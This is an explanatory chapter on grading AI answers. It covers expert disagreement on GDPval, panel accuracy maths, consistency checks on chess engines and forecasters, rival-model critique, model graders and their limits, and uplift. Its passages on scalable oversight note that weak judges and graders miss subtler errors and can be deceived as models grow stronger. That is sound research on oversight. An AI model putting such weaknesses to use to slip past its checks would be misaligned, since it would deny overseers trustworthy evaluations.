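An evaluator can often find the cause of a disagreement by having experts grade alone and then showing them another grader's work. If an expert then withdraws a verdict, that verdict was probably a mistake. If the experts keep their own verdicts but accept the other as reasonable, the question probably has several defensible answers. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts and an automatic grader separately scored answers to open-ended business cases. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54, close to the correlation between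 experts. Yet the experts rated 96% of the automatic grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. This suggests that in many cases both scores were defensible, although people tend to defer to a score once they have seen it.

### How GDPval's experts grade

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, including nursing and real estate. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by an experienced professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so grading one model took 1,980 comparisons and at least 2,000 hours of expert time.

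Removing the labels did not fully hide who had done the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement, or how often independent graders reach the same verdict. They scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and ½ for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and OpenAI's automatic grader. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would average 56%, so neither figure is high.

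The graders disagreed in large part because they had to judge which piece of work was better overall, which depends on style and layout as well as accuracy. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the reasons graders gave. Factual errors came up in only 2–3% of the samples for each model, while missing content and broken formatting were usually more common. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on following instructions, so two graders who weigh these differently could rank the same pair differently without either being mistaken.

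Experts agree far more often about narrow questions. *MKA* (2026), another test of professional work, uses the same measure of agreement for pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a calculated value is within a set tolerance. Its experts agreed 99.8% of the time, and its automatic grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. But if a task had 20 such checks and the grader's errors were independent, it would get all 20 right less than half the time. A list of checks can also fail to measure whether the work as a whole is good.

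Agreement on GDPval was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to distinguish from a professional's. Individual verdicts therefore become less reliable as models approach the professionals' level, when the result matters most.

### What 71% agreement implies

How often is an expert right if two experts agree 71% of the time? The answer requires some assumptions. Suppose that each comparison has two options and a true answer, that every expert has the same probability p of choosing it, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

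p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p = (1 + √0.42)/2, or about 82%.

A perfect grader would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. If p is the probability that one expert is right, a majority of three experts is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%, which is the panel's noise ceiling.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their automatic grader agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, within about 5 points of the 71% agreement between experts. But a perfect grader would agree with an expert 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the automatic grader would be right about 74% of the time and make nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert. It also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. The grader is based on GPT-5, and models tend to favor their own responses.

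The estimate of 82% depends on all comparisons being equally hard. Suppose instead that experts always agree on 42% of the comparisons and guess at random on the other 58%. Two experts would still agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). Even if every comparison had a true answer, each expert would be right only 71% of the time, and a majority of three would do no better, because combining random guesses adds no information.

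Three graders per comparison cannot distinguish these two situations. With two options, how often pairs of graders agree determines how often all three agree, about 56% of the time in both cases. Five graders could distinguish them, because they would split 3–2 on about 21% of comparisons if all were equally hard and on 36% if most were coin tosses.

Experts with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose every expert is wrong on 10% of comparisons for the same reason, such as an outdated rule they all learned, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. If two experts agree 71% of the time, each is then right only 72% of the time overall. A majority of three is right about 80% of the time, compared with 92% if all their mistakes were independent, and no panel of these experts, however large, can exceed 90%.

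When graders share a mistake, they agree more often but are less accurate, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule out shared mistakes. GDPval's experts lived mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. If they also recognised and disliked AI writing, they would have agreed more and been less fair to the models. An evaluator can look for shared bias by recruiting some graders who trained in other countries, or by having people rewrite some of the models' work in their own style and checking whether the verdicts change.

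### Expected accuracy

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use six datasets and nine models to study how disagreement among experts affects scores on tests whose answer key records the majority verdict. They assume that if a share p of the experts chose the majority label for a question, another similar expert would choose it with probability p. That expert's expected accuracy on the test is then the average of p across questions. If half the questions had unanimous panels and half had 3–2 splits, it would be 80%.

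They checked this on 500 chest X-rays. A panel of five radiologists had labelled each one for several conditions, and three other radiologists had taken the same test. Where the panel split 3–2, the expected accuracy was 60% and the other three averaged 63%. Where the panel was unanimous, the other three averaged 95%.

Random guessing on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% however certain the labels are. Experts' lead over guessing therefore shrinks from 45 points where the panel was unanimous to 13 where it split 3–2. For the same reason, a weak model can look almost as good as an expert in 3–2 cases. In spotting support devices, such as tubes, the radiologists scored 98% in unanimous cases, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 each scored 72%. In 3–2 cases, the radiologists scored 67% and the models 62% and 60%. The order of two models can also change. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 in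 3–2 cases but was worse in unanimous ones.

The results for enlarged hearts are less convincing. On F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real, Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists overall (0.66 to 0.68) but scored only half as high as they did in unanimous cases (0.35 to 0.70). But only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. In accuracy, Gemini 3 trailed by 7 points in unanimous cases and 6 points overall, so separating out the unanimous cases made little difference.

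Elangovan and colleagues advise evaluators to stratify results, reporting them separately for each level of certainty with the number of questions and labels behind each. They consider this essential when experts score low. For two-option questions, they would not draw conclusions about a model's quality from an overall score below 80%. Stratifying requires several labels per question, because evaluators can't tell from a single label how many experts would disagree. They also argue that when two experts disagree and a third decides, the third expert's decision is only one more opinion.

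Their mammography comparison has a flaw that other evaluators should avoid. They had no independent doctor to compare with the AI system, so they simulated one by drawing at random from the same labels they had used to make the answer key. The simulated doctor therefore always scored 100% on cases where the original doctors agreed. The same problem arises whenever evaluators score an expert against a majority that includes the expert's own vote. Under the earlier assumptions, a member of a three-person panel matches the panel's majority 86% of the time, but an equally good outsider matches it only 77%.

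### When the model is better than the panel

A model that answers correctly loses a point wherever the majority of experts is wrong, as it would with an ordinary error in an answer key. Suppose three experts, each right 82% of the time, judge every yes-or-no question, and that their errors and the model's are independent. A model that is right 98% of the time would score about 90% against the experts' majority. Another model that always predicted the majority verdict would score 100%, although it would be right only about 91% of the time.

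Separating unanimous verdicts from 2–1 verdicts can partly reveal this. Under the same assumptions, a perfect model would match 99% of unanimous verdicts and 82% of 2–1 verdicts, while a typical outside expert would match 82% and 71%. A model with match rates close to the perfect model's is probably better than a typical expert, as long as the experts don't share many mistakes. On the chest X-rays, though, radiologists scored 95% in unanimous cases, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

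No score against the majority can show that a model is better than the panel as a whole, because the panel's own majority scores 100% by definition. That takes evidence from outside the vote, such as a later outcome, or experts who change their verdict after seeing the model's reasons. (The next section covers answers that the panel cannot fully understand.)

### Combining the experts' verdicts

The simplest remedy is a larger panel. If each expert is right 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 96% of the time and a majority of seven about 98%. An evaluator can save money by adding two graders only when the first three disagree. Two more votes can't overturn a unanimous three, so the verdict is always the same as that of a full panel of five, with fewer than four graders per comparison on average. But extra graders correct only independent mistakes.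 They can't supply missing information, and on matters of taste they only measure more precisely which answer is more popular.

Written reasons and a second round help more when an expert has overlooked something or the instructions are vague. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at Forum AI, which builds automatic graders for subjects such as political news. Experts explain each rating, and when two of them disagree, a senior expert decides. If they keep disagreeing about the same standard, Forum AI rewrites the standard. Where informed people hold different views, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

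Forum AI aims for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65, just below the target, on which way the non-neutral answers leaned.

Rewriting a standard can also impose one answer to a contested question. For example, Forum AI's rules count an answer as neutral if it argues for one side because the user asked it to. Experts can apply this rule consistently even if other definitions of neutrality are also reasonable. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that equally qualified experts might have set different standards, and plan to record ambiguous cases instead of giving each a single label. Evaluators who use a second round of voting should keep the first votes, because people may change their verdicts out of deference to a senior colleague.

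Statistical models give more weight to more accurate graders. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts by treating the majority verdicts as provisional answers and calculating how often each grader matches them. It then recounts the votes, with more weight for graders who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and two others 70%. A simple majority is right 89% of the time. The best weights are proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a grader's accuracy. This gives 2.9 for the first expert and 0.85 for each of the others, so the first expert outvotes the other two and the panel is right 95% of the time.

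This method needs many verdicts from each grader. After 20 comparisons, the standard error of an 82% accuracy rate is nearly 9 points, even if the evaluator knows all the correct answers. The basic method also assumes that graders make mistakes independently. If two graders share a bias, the method can count their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give less weight to a third grader who is right. Evaluators can check for this with hidden comparisons that have known answers, like DeepFact's hidden claims.

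When a real outcome later becomes known, it can correct experts' individual and shared mistakes, and it may supply information the panel lacked. An outcome cannot settle a question with several defensible answers, such as which of two well-designed brochures is better. For these questions, the evaluator should report the spread of opinion, for instance that 60% of experts preferred the model's version. But on factual questions, rewarding a model for matching the spread teaches it to reproduce the experts' mistakes.

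Whichever method evaluators choose, they can check whether the result depends on any one expert by leaving out each expert in turn. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find errors in image datasets, did this with a panel of three experts whose agreement on mislabelled images was low (alpha = 0.42). The same method came first whichever expert was left out, so no single expert determined which method won. This check would not reveal a mistake that all three shared. The leading method was only slightly better than chance, with a 56–60% probability of rating a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one.

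### What a win rate above 50% means

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original GDPval results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in 2026. As Epoch AI notes, the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate that includes ties, and the two are easy to confuse. A model that wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% has a wins-or-ties rate of 55%, even though it loses more often than it wins. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a score of 42.5%, which is below the 50% that a model would score if it won as often as it lost.

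With perfect graders, a win rate of 60% would mean the model's work was better than a professional's on 60% of the tasks. Each comparison is with one piece of work by one professional, so a model can win more than 50% of comparisons by being slightly better than a typical professional, even if the best people in the occupation would beat it every time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest using work by increasingly strong models as the baseline once human work no longer provides a useful comparison.

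Graders' random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%. If graders are right 82% of the time, a measured win rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 65%, and even a model that was always better would win only 82% of its comparisons. GPT-5.5's 84.9% exceeds that limit, so either ties account for part of it or graders are more accurate when one piece of work is clearly better. Unlike random mistakes, a preference that graders share can move the measured win rate away from 50% when the true rate is 50%. If graders favor polished slides, a model could win most comparisons with work that was better presented but no more accurate.

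A win rate also treats all losses alike. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, the experts preferred the model's work in 23% of ratings. In about half, they called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 29% they called it bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all the ratings were catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost up to 61% of its comparisons, so nearly 2% of its work may have been dangerous to use. Nobody rated the professionals' losing work in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether people make such mistakes less often.

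Finally, the win rate applies to tasks with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length and left it to work out what was missing. Employees often have to do the same, which may be one reason models fell short in Hong's test at Epoch AI.

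## Grading answers that no expert can check in full

A panel's vote means little if its members can't follow the work they are grading. Evaluators in that position can't certify that an answer is correct, but they can still search for errors, either by looking for answers that contradict each other or by asking critics for specific evidence of an error, such as a failed step in a proof. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

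### Checking a model's answers against each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a general way to find contradictions in a model's answers. The evaluator picks questions that are related in a way that constrains their correct answers, even though nobody knows those answers. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

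"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests whether related answers agree with each other. One test subject is Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The rating should stay the same after swapping the two sides' pieces, playing the only legal move, or rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling. Playing Leela's own recommended move should barely change the rating, because the rating already assumes best play.

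Leela passed nearly all of these checks. But its ratings differed by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, on about 180 of 200,000 rotated or reflected boards (0.09%) and after about 120 of 400,000 recommended moves (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

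Searching eight times as many positions cut Leela's failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. The number of failures found also depends on how the evaluator looks for them. A genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions that cause the largest discrepancies, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As with KataGo, an evaluator can learn little from ordinary play about what an adversary could find.

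The same checks found far more contradictions in forecasts. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases, and rewording a question moved the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5%. In 16% of cases, its forecasts for successive years broke an obvious pattern, such as that the number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall. It did worst on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 strongly violated this rule in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5, a much smaller improvement than on the simpler rules.

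Fluri and colleagues infer that complicated rules may keep exposing mistakes as models improve. That is plausible, but their scoring exaggerates the difference between complicated and simple rules. They take the square root of the discrepancy for Bayes' rule but not for the simpler probability rules. A gap of 0.04 between the two products that should be equal under Bayes' rule therefore counts as a strong violation, while the threshold for the negation rule is a gap of 0.2.

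In law, where people often disagree about the right decision, researchers asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects and then altered the criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The researchers also tested a model that predicts whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

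A violation of a consistency rule proves that the model made a mistake, as long as the rule applies. Two wordings of a question may differ slightly in meaning, so people have to check them. Models also vary from run to run, although when Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions, this randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. A proven mistake doesn't show that people would do better, since the chess engine Leela makes such mistakes and still beats every human player.

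Passing proves much less than failing does, because a chess program that rated every position 0 would satisfy all the chess rules, and a model that denied bail to everyone would satisfy the bail rule.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Later researchers measured the size of a contradiction by how much a bettor could profit from it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a model that put a 40.0% chance on a small fall in a share price, 38.3% on a small rise and 81.7% on one or the other. A bettor who treats these as prices for $1 bets can buy the two separate bets for 78.3 cents and sell the combined one for 81.7 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, leaving a profit of 3.4 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and forecasts that obey the laws of probability never allow one.

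Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in largely the same order as coherence did (a rank correlation of 0.91). Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. An evaluator can therefore use coherence to get a fairly sharp ranking before any outcome is known.

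The ranking is only a proxy for accuracy, because a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but nearly always wrong. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also increase the profit tenfold, so an evaluator has to prompt every model in exactly the same way.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten consistency rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and found that some track accuracy much better than others. The most informative rule requires the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second given the first, to equal the chance of both. Violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively,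 perhaps partly because always answering 50% satisfies this rule.

Researchers then tried to improve a forecaster by adjusting its answers until they were consistent with one another. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. Consistency and accuracy seem to be correlated mainly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. If developers start training for consistency, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes, that correlation could weaken, so evaluators should keep some consistency rules out of training.

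Easy consistency rules also stop being useful when most models do very well on them, as they did on the two simple measures in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). Asking related questions in separate sessions makes the test harder, because a model that sees them together can make its answers match. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses both set-ups and treats consistency within a single chat as the weaker requirement.

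Consistency checks are most useful for forecasting questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so evaluators can compare forecasters long before then.

### Letting rival models find the error

A consistency check needs related questions, which many hard problems don't have. For these problems, Marro and colleagues have models look for errors in one another's answers. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces valid, concrete evidence that it is wrong.

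First, a model writes a question and answers it. Every other model may then challenge the answer or argue that the question is ill-posed, and one successful challenge removes the question. This excludes most trick questions and nonsense. It also excludes any question that its author can't answer convincingly, so the test is limited to questions that the best current model can solve.

A rival model then answers the question or gives up, in which case the author wins. If the rival answers, the author must accept the answer or criticise it by naming a specific error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to verify. The two models can debate the criticism for up to five turns each. The other models vote on the criticism, and if they are not unanimous, a person decides.

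The human judge rules only on the criticism. In one case, an answer in functional analysis called a quantity the "trace norm", and the critic pointed out that it was the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. A judge can settle that by comparing two definitions, without following the rest of the answer. But a wrong answer can win under this rule. If a critic says a proof is circular when its real fault is a missing case, the judge rejects the criticism and the answer stands.

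Marro and colleagues turn the results into scores with the formula

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(answerer strength − question difficulty)))

which has the same form as the Rasch model described earlier. At most seven rivals answer each question, too few to estimate its difficulty well, so the statistical model assumes that questions by the same author are similarly difficult unless the results suggest otherwise.

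"Difficulty" here also depends on how well the question's author spots errors. If rivals get a question wrong half the time but its author notices only 40% of their errors, 80% of their answers pass as correct and the question looks easy.

### The experiment

Marro and colleagues ran the process with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, for a total of 352, and the other seven models attempted each question, giving 2,464 answers. After the attacks on the models' answers to their own questions, 271 questions and 1,897 of the other models' answers remained. The four strongest models wrote a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight.

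People spent about 90 hours on rulings. They ruled on 186 claims, including those from preliminary trials. If the 90 hours cover all of these claims, each took about half an hour on average, which is little time for a test of research-style mathematics.

The resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics contests. Four of the models scored above 80% on all three contests and the other four scored below 30%, so a method that put the strong four above the weak four and ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment is good evidence that the process can tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but it provides very little evidence about whether the process can rank GPT-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators need that kind of comparison when people can no longer check the answers.

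The scores also predicted 92% of results on questions held back from the fitting, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answer survives. The wide range of models makes these predictions easier too.

### Do weak judges show that people will cope?

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with models, including GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models it judged. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations between 0.98 and 1. They take this as a sign that people could still judge such disputes after models outperform them.

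The result is weaker than it looks because few outcomes depended on a human ruling. People ruled on criticisms of answers in 44 of the 1,897 results (2.3%), so replacing only those rulings could hardly have changed the rankings. Even if the weak models had ruled on every criticism, two thirds of the results would have stayed the same, because the authors accepted 1,201 answers without objection and the rival gave no answer in 78 cases.

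Many disputes were also easy to judge because, under the judges' instructions, a concession by the answerer meant that the critic was right. A judge could often rule correctly by noticing the concession. GPT-3.5 still misjudged the dispute about norms. The answerer conceded, and GPT-3.5 explained that the criticism was valid but then recorded a verdict for the answerer.

GPT-3.5 is also an imperfect stand-in for an outmatched person. It judged disputes that people with advanced degrees could settle, about errors that another model had already found and explained. An outmatched mathematician may face a dispute in which both sides sound right and nobody can tell which one is right. Weak models could help test that case too, but only on disputes where someone knows the truth and the answerer skilfully defends a wrong answer instead of conceding.

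The largest gap is in the 1,201 unchallenged answers, which only the question's author examined. Any error it missed counts as a success for the answerer. If 300 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and the critic catches 70% of them, 790 answers survive, of which 90 (11%) are wrong. If the errors become subtler and the critic catches only 20%, 940 survive, of which 240 (26%) are wrong. The answerer's score would rise from 79% to 94% only because its errors were harder to detect.

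Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a later critic may refute an answer that survives today. An evaluator can therefore store the surviving answers and have each new model attack them. The original critics missed at least as many errors as the new models find. As in an answer-key audit, experts should also check a random sample of the unchallenged answers and of the models' unanimous verdicts, which Marro and colleagues accepted without human review.

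### How much expert time a model grader can save

Using models as graders seems an obvious way to save scarce expert time. Usually, a model grades every answer and experts grade a small random sample of them. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate how much too high or too low the model's grades are, then corrects the overall score.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an unbiased correction based on a random sample can at most halve the number of expert labels needed when the grader is no more accurate at judging answers than the evaluated model is at producing them.

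A grader that gives the correct verdict on 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones can still be mistaken in half of its rejections. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, this grader rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. Only an expert can tell which of these 180 rejections are mistakes.

The grader makes each expert label worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. Here ρ² is 0.39, so each label is worth 1.64, and about 610 labels with the grader are as informative as 1,000 without it. Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the grader is no better than the model it grades, which limits the factor to 2. In their tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the factor was usually well below 2 and exceeded it only when leading models graded a much weaker one.

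High agreement with experts doesn't remove this limit. If the evaluated model is right 95% of the time, a grader that approves every answer is also correct 95% of the time, even though its verdicts give no information about which answers are right.

Without correction, a weaker grader distorts rankings just as a faulty answer key does. Dorner and colleagues proved that it can exactly reverse them. This happens when the grader's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the key and every model gets right every question that the grader gets right.

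The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can make each expert label as useful as up to four labels without the grader. This is the best argument for asking graders to verify a specific witness instead of judging a whole answer. But every version of the method needs some expert labels, so halving the number doesn't help if no expert can reliably label even a small sample.

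### Alarms that need no correct answers

If two graders give opposite verdicts on the same answer, one of them is wrong, even when nobody knows the correct verdict. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole tests. The evaluator states how accurate the graders need to be, then checks whether any possible answer key would make all of them that accurate. If none would, at least one grader is less accurate than required.

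If two graders disagree on 30 of 100 right-or-wrong verdicts, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. One of them must have made at least 15, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. As long as each answer really is either right or wrong, this reasoning holds for any subject, however similar the graders are, and never raises a false alarm about their accuracy.

The alarm can't identify which grader is bad, and it doesn't go off if all the graders make the same mistakes, so two copies of one model would rarely trigger it. It can rule out a set of graders with little effort, but it gives no reason to trust a set that doesn't trigger it.

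In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to choosing graders for an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. They compared five graders' scores with one another and checked whether any of them favored related models. This exposed several problems, including cut-off responses and accusations of made-up content that only one grader made. They could not tell whether any grader was accurate, because no dental hygiene expert had yet graded the responses.

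Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that this method resists deception better as the models being scored become stronger relative to the weaker model scoring them, whereas model graders usually become easier to deceive. If this result holds up, the method would be very useful here. It is better suited to catching a model that misleads than one that shares an honest mistake with its peers, because a shared mistake also helps to predict the peers' answers.

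### Testing a grader with seeded errors

The most direct way to learn what a grader misses is to give it known errors, like those in DeepFact's hidden claims. The evaluator starts with answers known to be right, such as solutions that match a formal proof, and inserts one error in each, for example a reversed inequality, a missing condition, or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. The evaluator then mixes these with unaltered answers, because a grader that rejected everything would catch every inserted error.

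The grader should also have to say where the error is, or it could get credit for rejecting an answer for a bad reason. A person or model then has to decide whether the grader has identified the seeded error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses a small language model for this and acknowledges that the matching adds uncertainty, since no person audited it. Checking a random sample of the matches by hand would show how much uncertainty the matching adds.

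A single miss rate can be misleading because it depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a grader misses 5% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. If 80% of the seeded errors are obvious, its overall miss rate is 16%. If 80% of a strong model's real errors are subtle, the grader will miss 49% of them. The evaluator should report miss rates separately by difficulty. Difficulty can be measured by how long an expert takes to find an error after being told there is one. Seeded errors should also include real mistakes by strong models that someone caught later, since these are more natural than errors an evaluator would invent.

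Evaluators can then use miss rates to correct a score. If a grader approves 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and it approves 84% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this kind of correction and lets the error rates vary between groups of answers. This variation matters because, if the model's errors are subtle and the grader approves 70% of them, the same 84% approval rate means an accuracy of only 56%.

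### Rehearsing where the truth is known

Seeded errors test only the grader. The evaluator can test a whole procedure, including its critics, debates and judges, by running it on problems with known answers and hiding those answers from everyone taking part. The judges should be clearly weaker than the models they judge, as human judges will be.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how well a weaker model can judge a stronger model's answers, using 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles and five pairs of models. The judge decided whether the stronger model's answer was right after hearing either the model's defense alone or both the defense and a critic. In the pair with the widest gap in ability, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge 12.5%.

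In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score (an average of F1 for right and wrong answers) by 7 to 16 points, mostly by improving its detection of wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked fewer claims for itself after a critic had commented. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, which suggests that the five-turn debates in Marro and colleagues' process may add little.

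Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge will verify what the critic says, before relying on the critic. They treat this rule as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. They also haven't tested it on work such as essays or research plans, where no program can supply the hidden truth.

When a grading method is rehearsed on questions with known answers, the choice of questions can hide the most dangerous errors. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests weaker judges on 620 expert-level questions with known answers, but only ones on which two strong models disagree. That selection suits a study of disputes, but it misses the errors that both models share.

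Evaluators cannot rehearse with a model stronger than any that exists, but they can repeat the rehearsal with weaker and weaker judges to see how the results change as the gap in ability between judge and model widens. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Engels and colleagues in which every oversight method became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger. If judges' accuracy falls from 90% to 75% as the gap widens, evaluators should expect less than 75% when the gap is wider still.

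## What a superhuman score says about uplift

Even a carefully checked test score measures only how well a model answers questions by itself. Hospitals, employers and governments usually want to know the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use, normally including at least a search engine. The mammography trial measured something close to this by comparing radiologists with and without AI support. Most evaluations test only the model, so readers have to infer the uplift.

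### Ways to state the gain

Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 15% succeed when they also have a model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, and the success rate triples. A rise from 60% to 70% is also 10 points, but the success rate grows by a factor of about 1.2. Researchers often report an odds ratio instead, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the rise from 5% to 15%, the odds ratio is about 3.4, so readers who mistake it for a ratio of success rates will overestimate the gain.

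*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses a stricter standard, defining "real uplift" as raising an untrained person's practical skills until they can competently carry out a complex technical task. By this standard, a model that helps novices reach the fifth step of a procedure instead of the second provides no real uplift if they still cannot complete the procedure competently.

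Uplift at work is harder to state because people change what they do once they have a model. In May 2026 METR distinguished uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose an analyst spends 36 hours a week on reports and 4 on charts, and a model makes charts ten times faster but doesn't help with reports. The old workload now takes 36.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.1. The analyst then starts spending half the week on charts. Without the model, that week's output would have taken 220 hours, a speed-up of 5.5. The gain in value is probably between the two, because most of the extra charts weren't worth making when they took ten times as long.

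In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. One difficulty is that workers can't observe what they would have produced without AI.

### From a score to a result

An evaluator who concludes that people will achieve more with a model because it beats experts on a test is assuming several things that the score doesn't establish. One is that the test covers the bottleneck, the point at which people now fail. For example, a model that answers every question about tax law won't help a business whose problem is lost receipts.

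Users also have to be able to elicit the model's ability. Experts normally write benchmark questions, selecting the relevant facts and putting them in technical terms, but a novice asking about a failed experiment may not know which facts matter.

A model may give good advice in one answer and bad advice in the next, equally fluently, so users need to be able to tell which to follow. For a superhuman score to indicate uplift, carrying out the advice must also not depend on skills the test left out, such as steady hands or persuading a supplier to deliver on time.

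The success rates at each of these steps multiply. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a field correctly and experts answer 50%. A novice asks the model the right question 60% of the time, follows a correct answer 80% of the time and has the practical skill to carry it out 30% of the time. The novice then succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 13%, of the time. Without the model, the same novice might find the right method by searching the web 40% of the time and carry it out equally well, which would give a success rate of 12%. A model that far outperforms experts would therefore raise the novice's success rate by about one percentage point, and a perfect model would raise it by about one more.

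A person and a model can also do better together than the model alone, since the person can ask follow-up questions or compare several models' answers. Measuring the size of the uplift, and sometimes its direction, therefore requires studies of people.

### Novices on written biology tests

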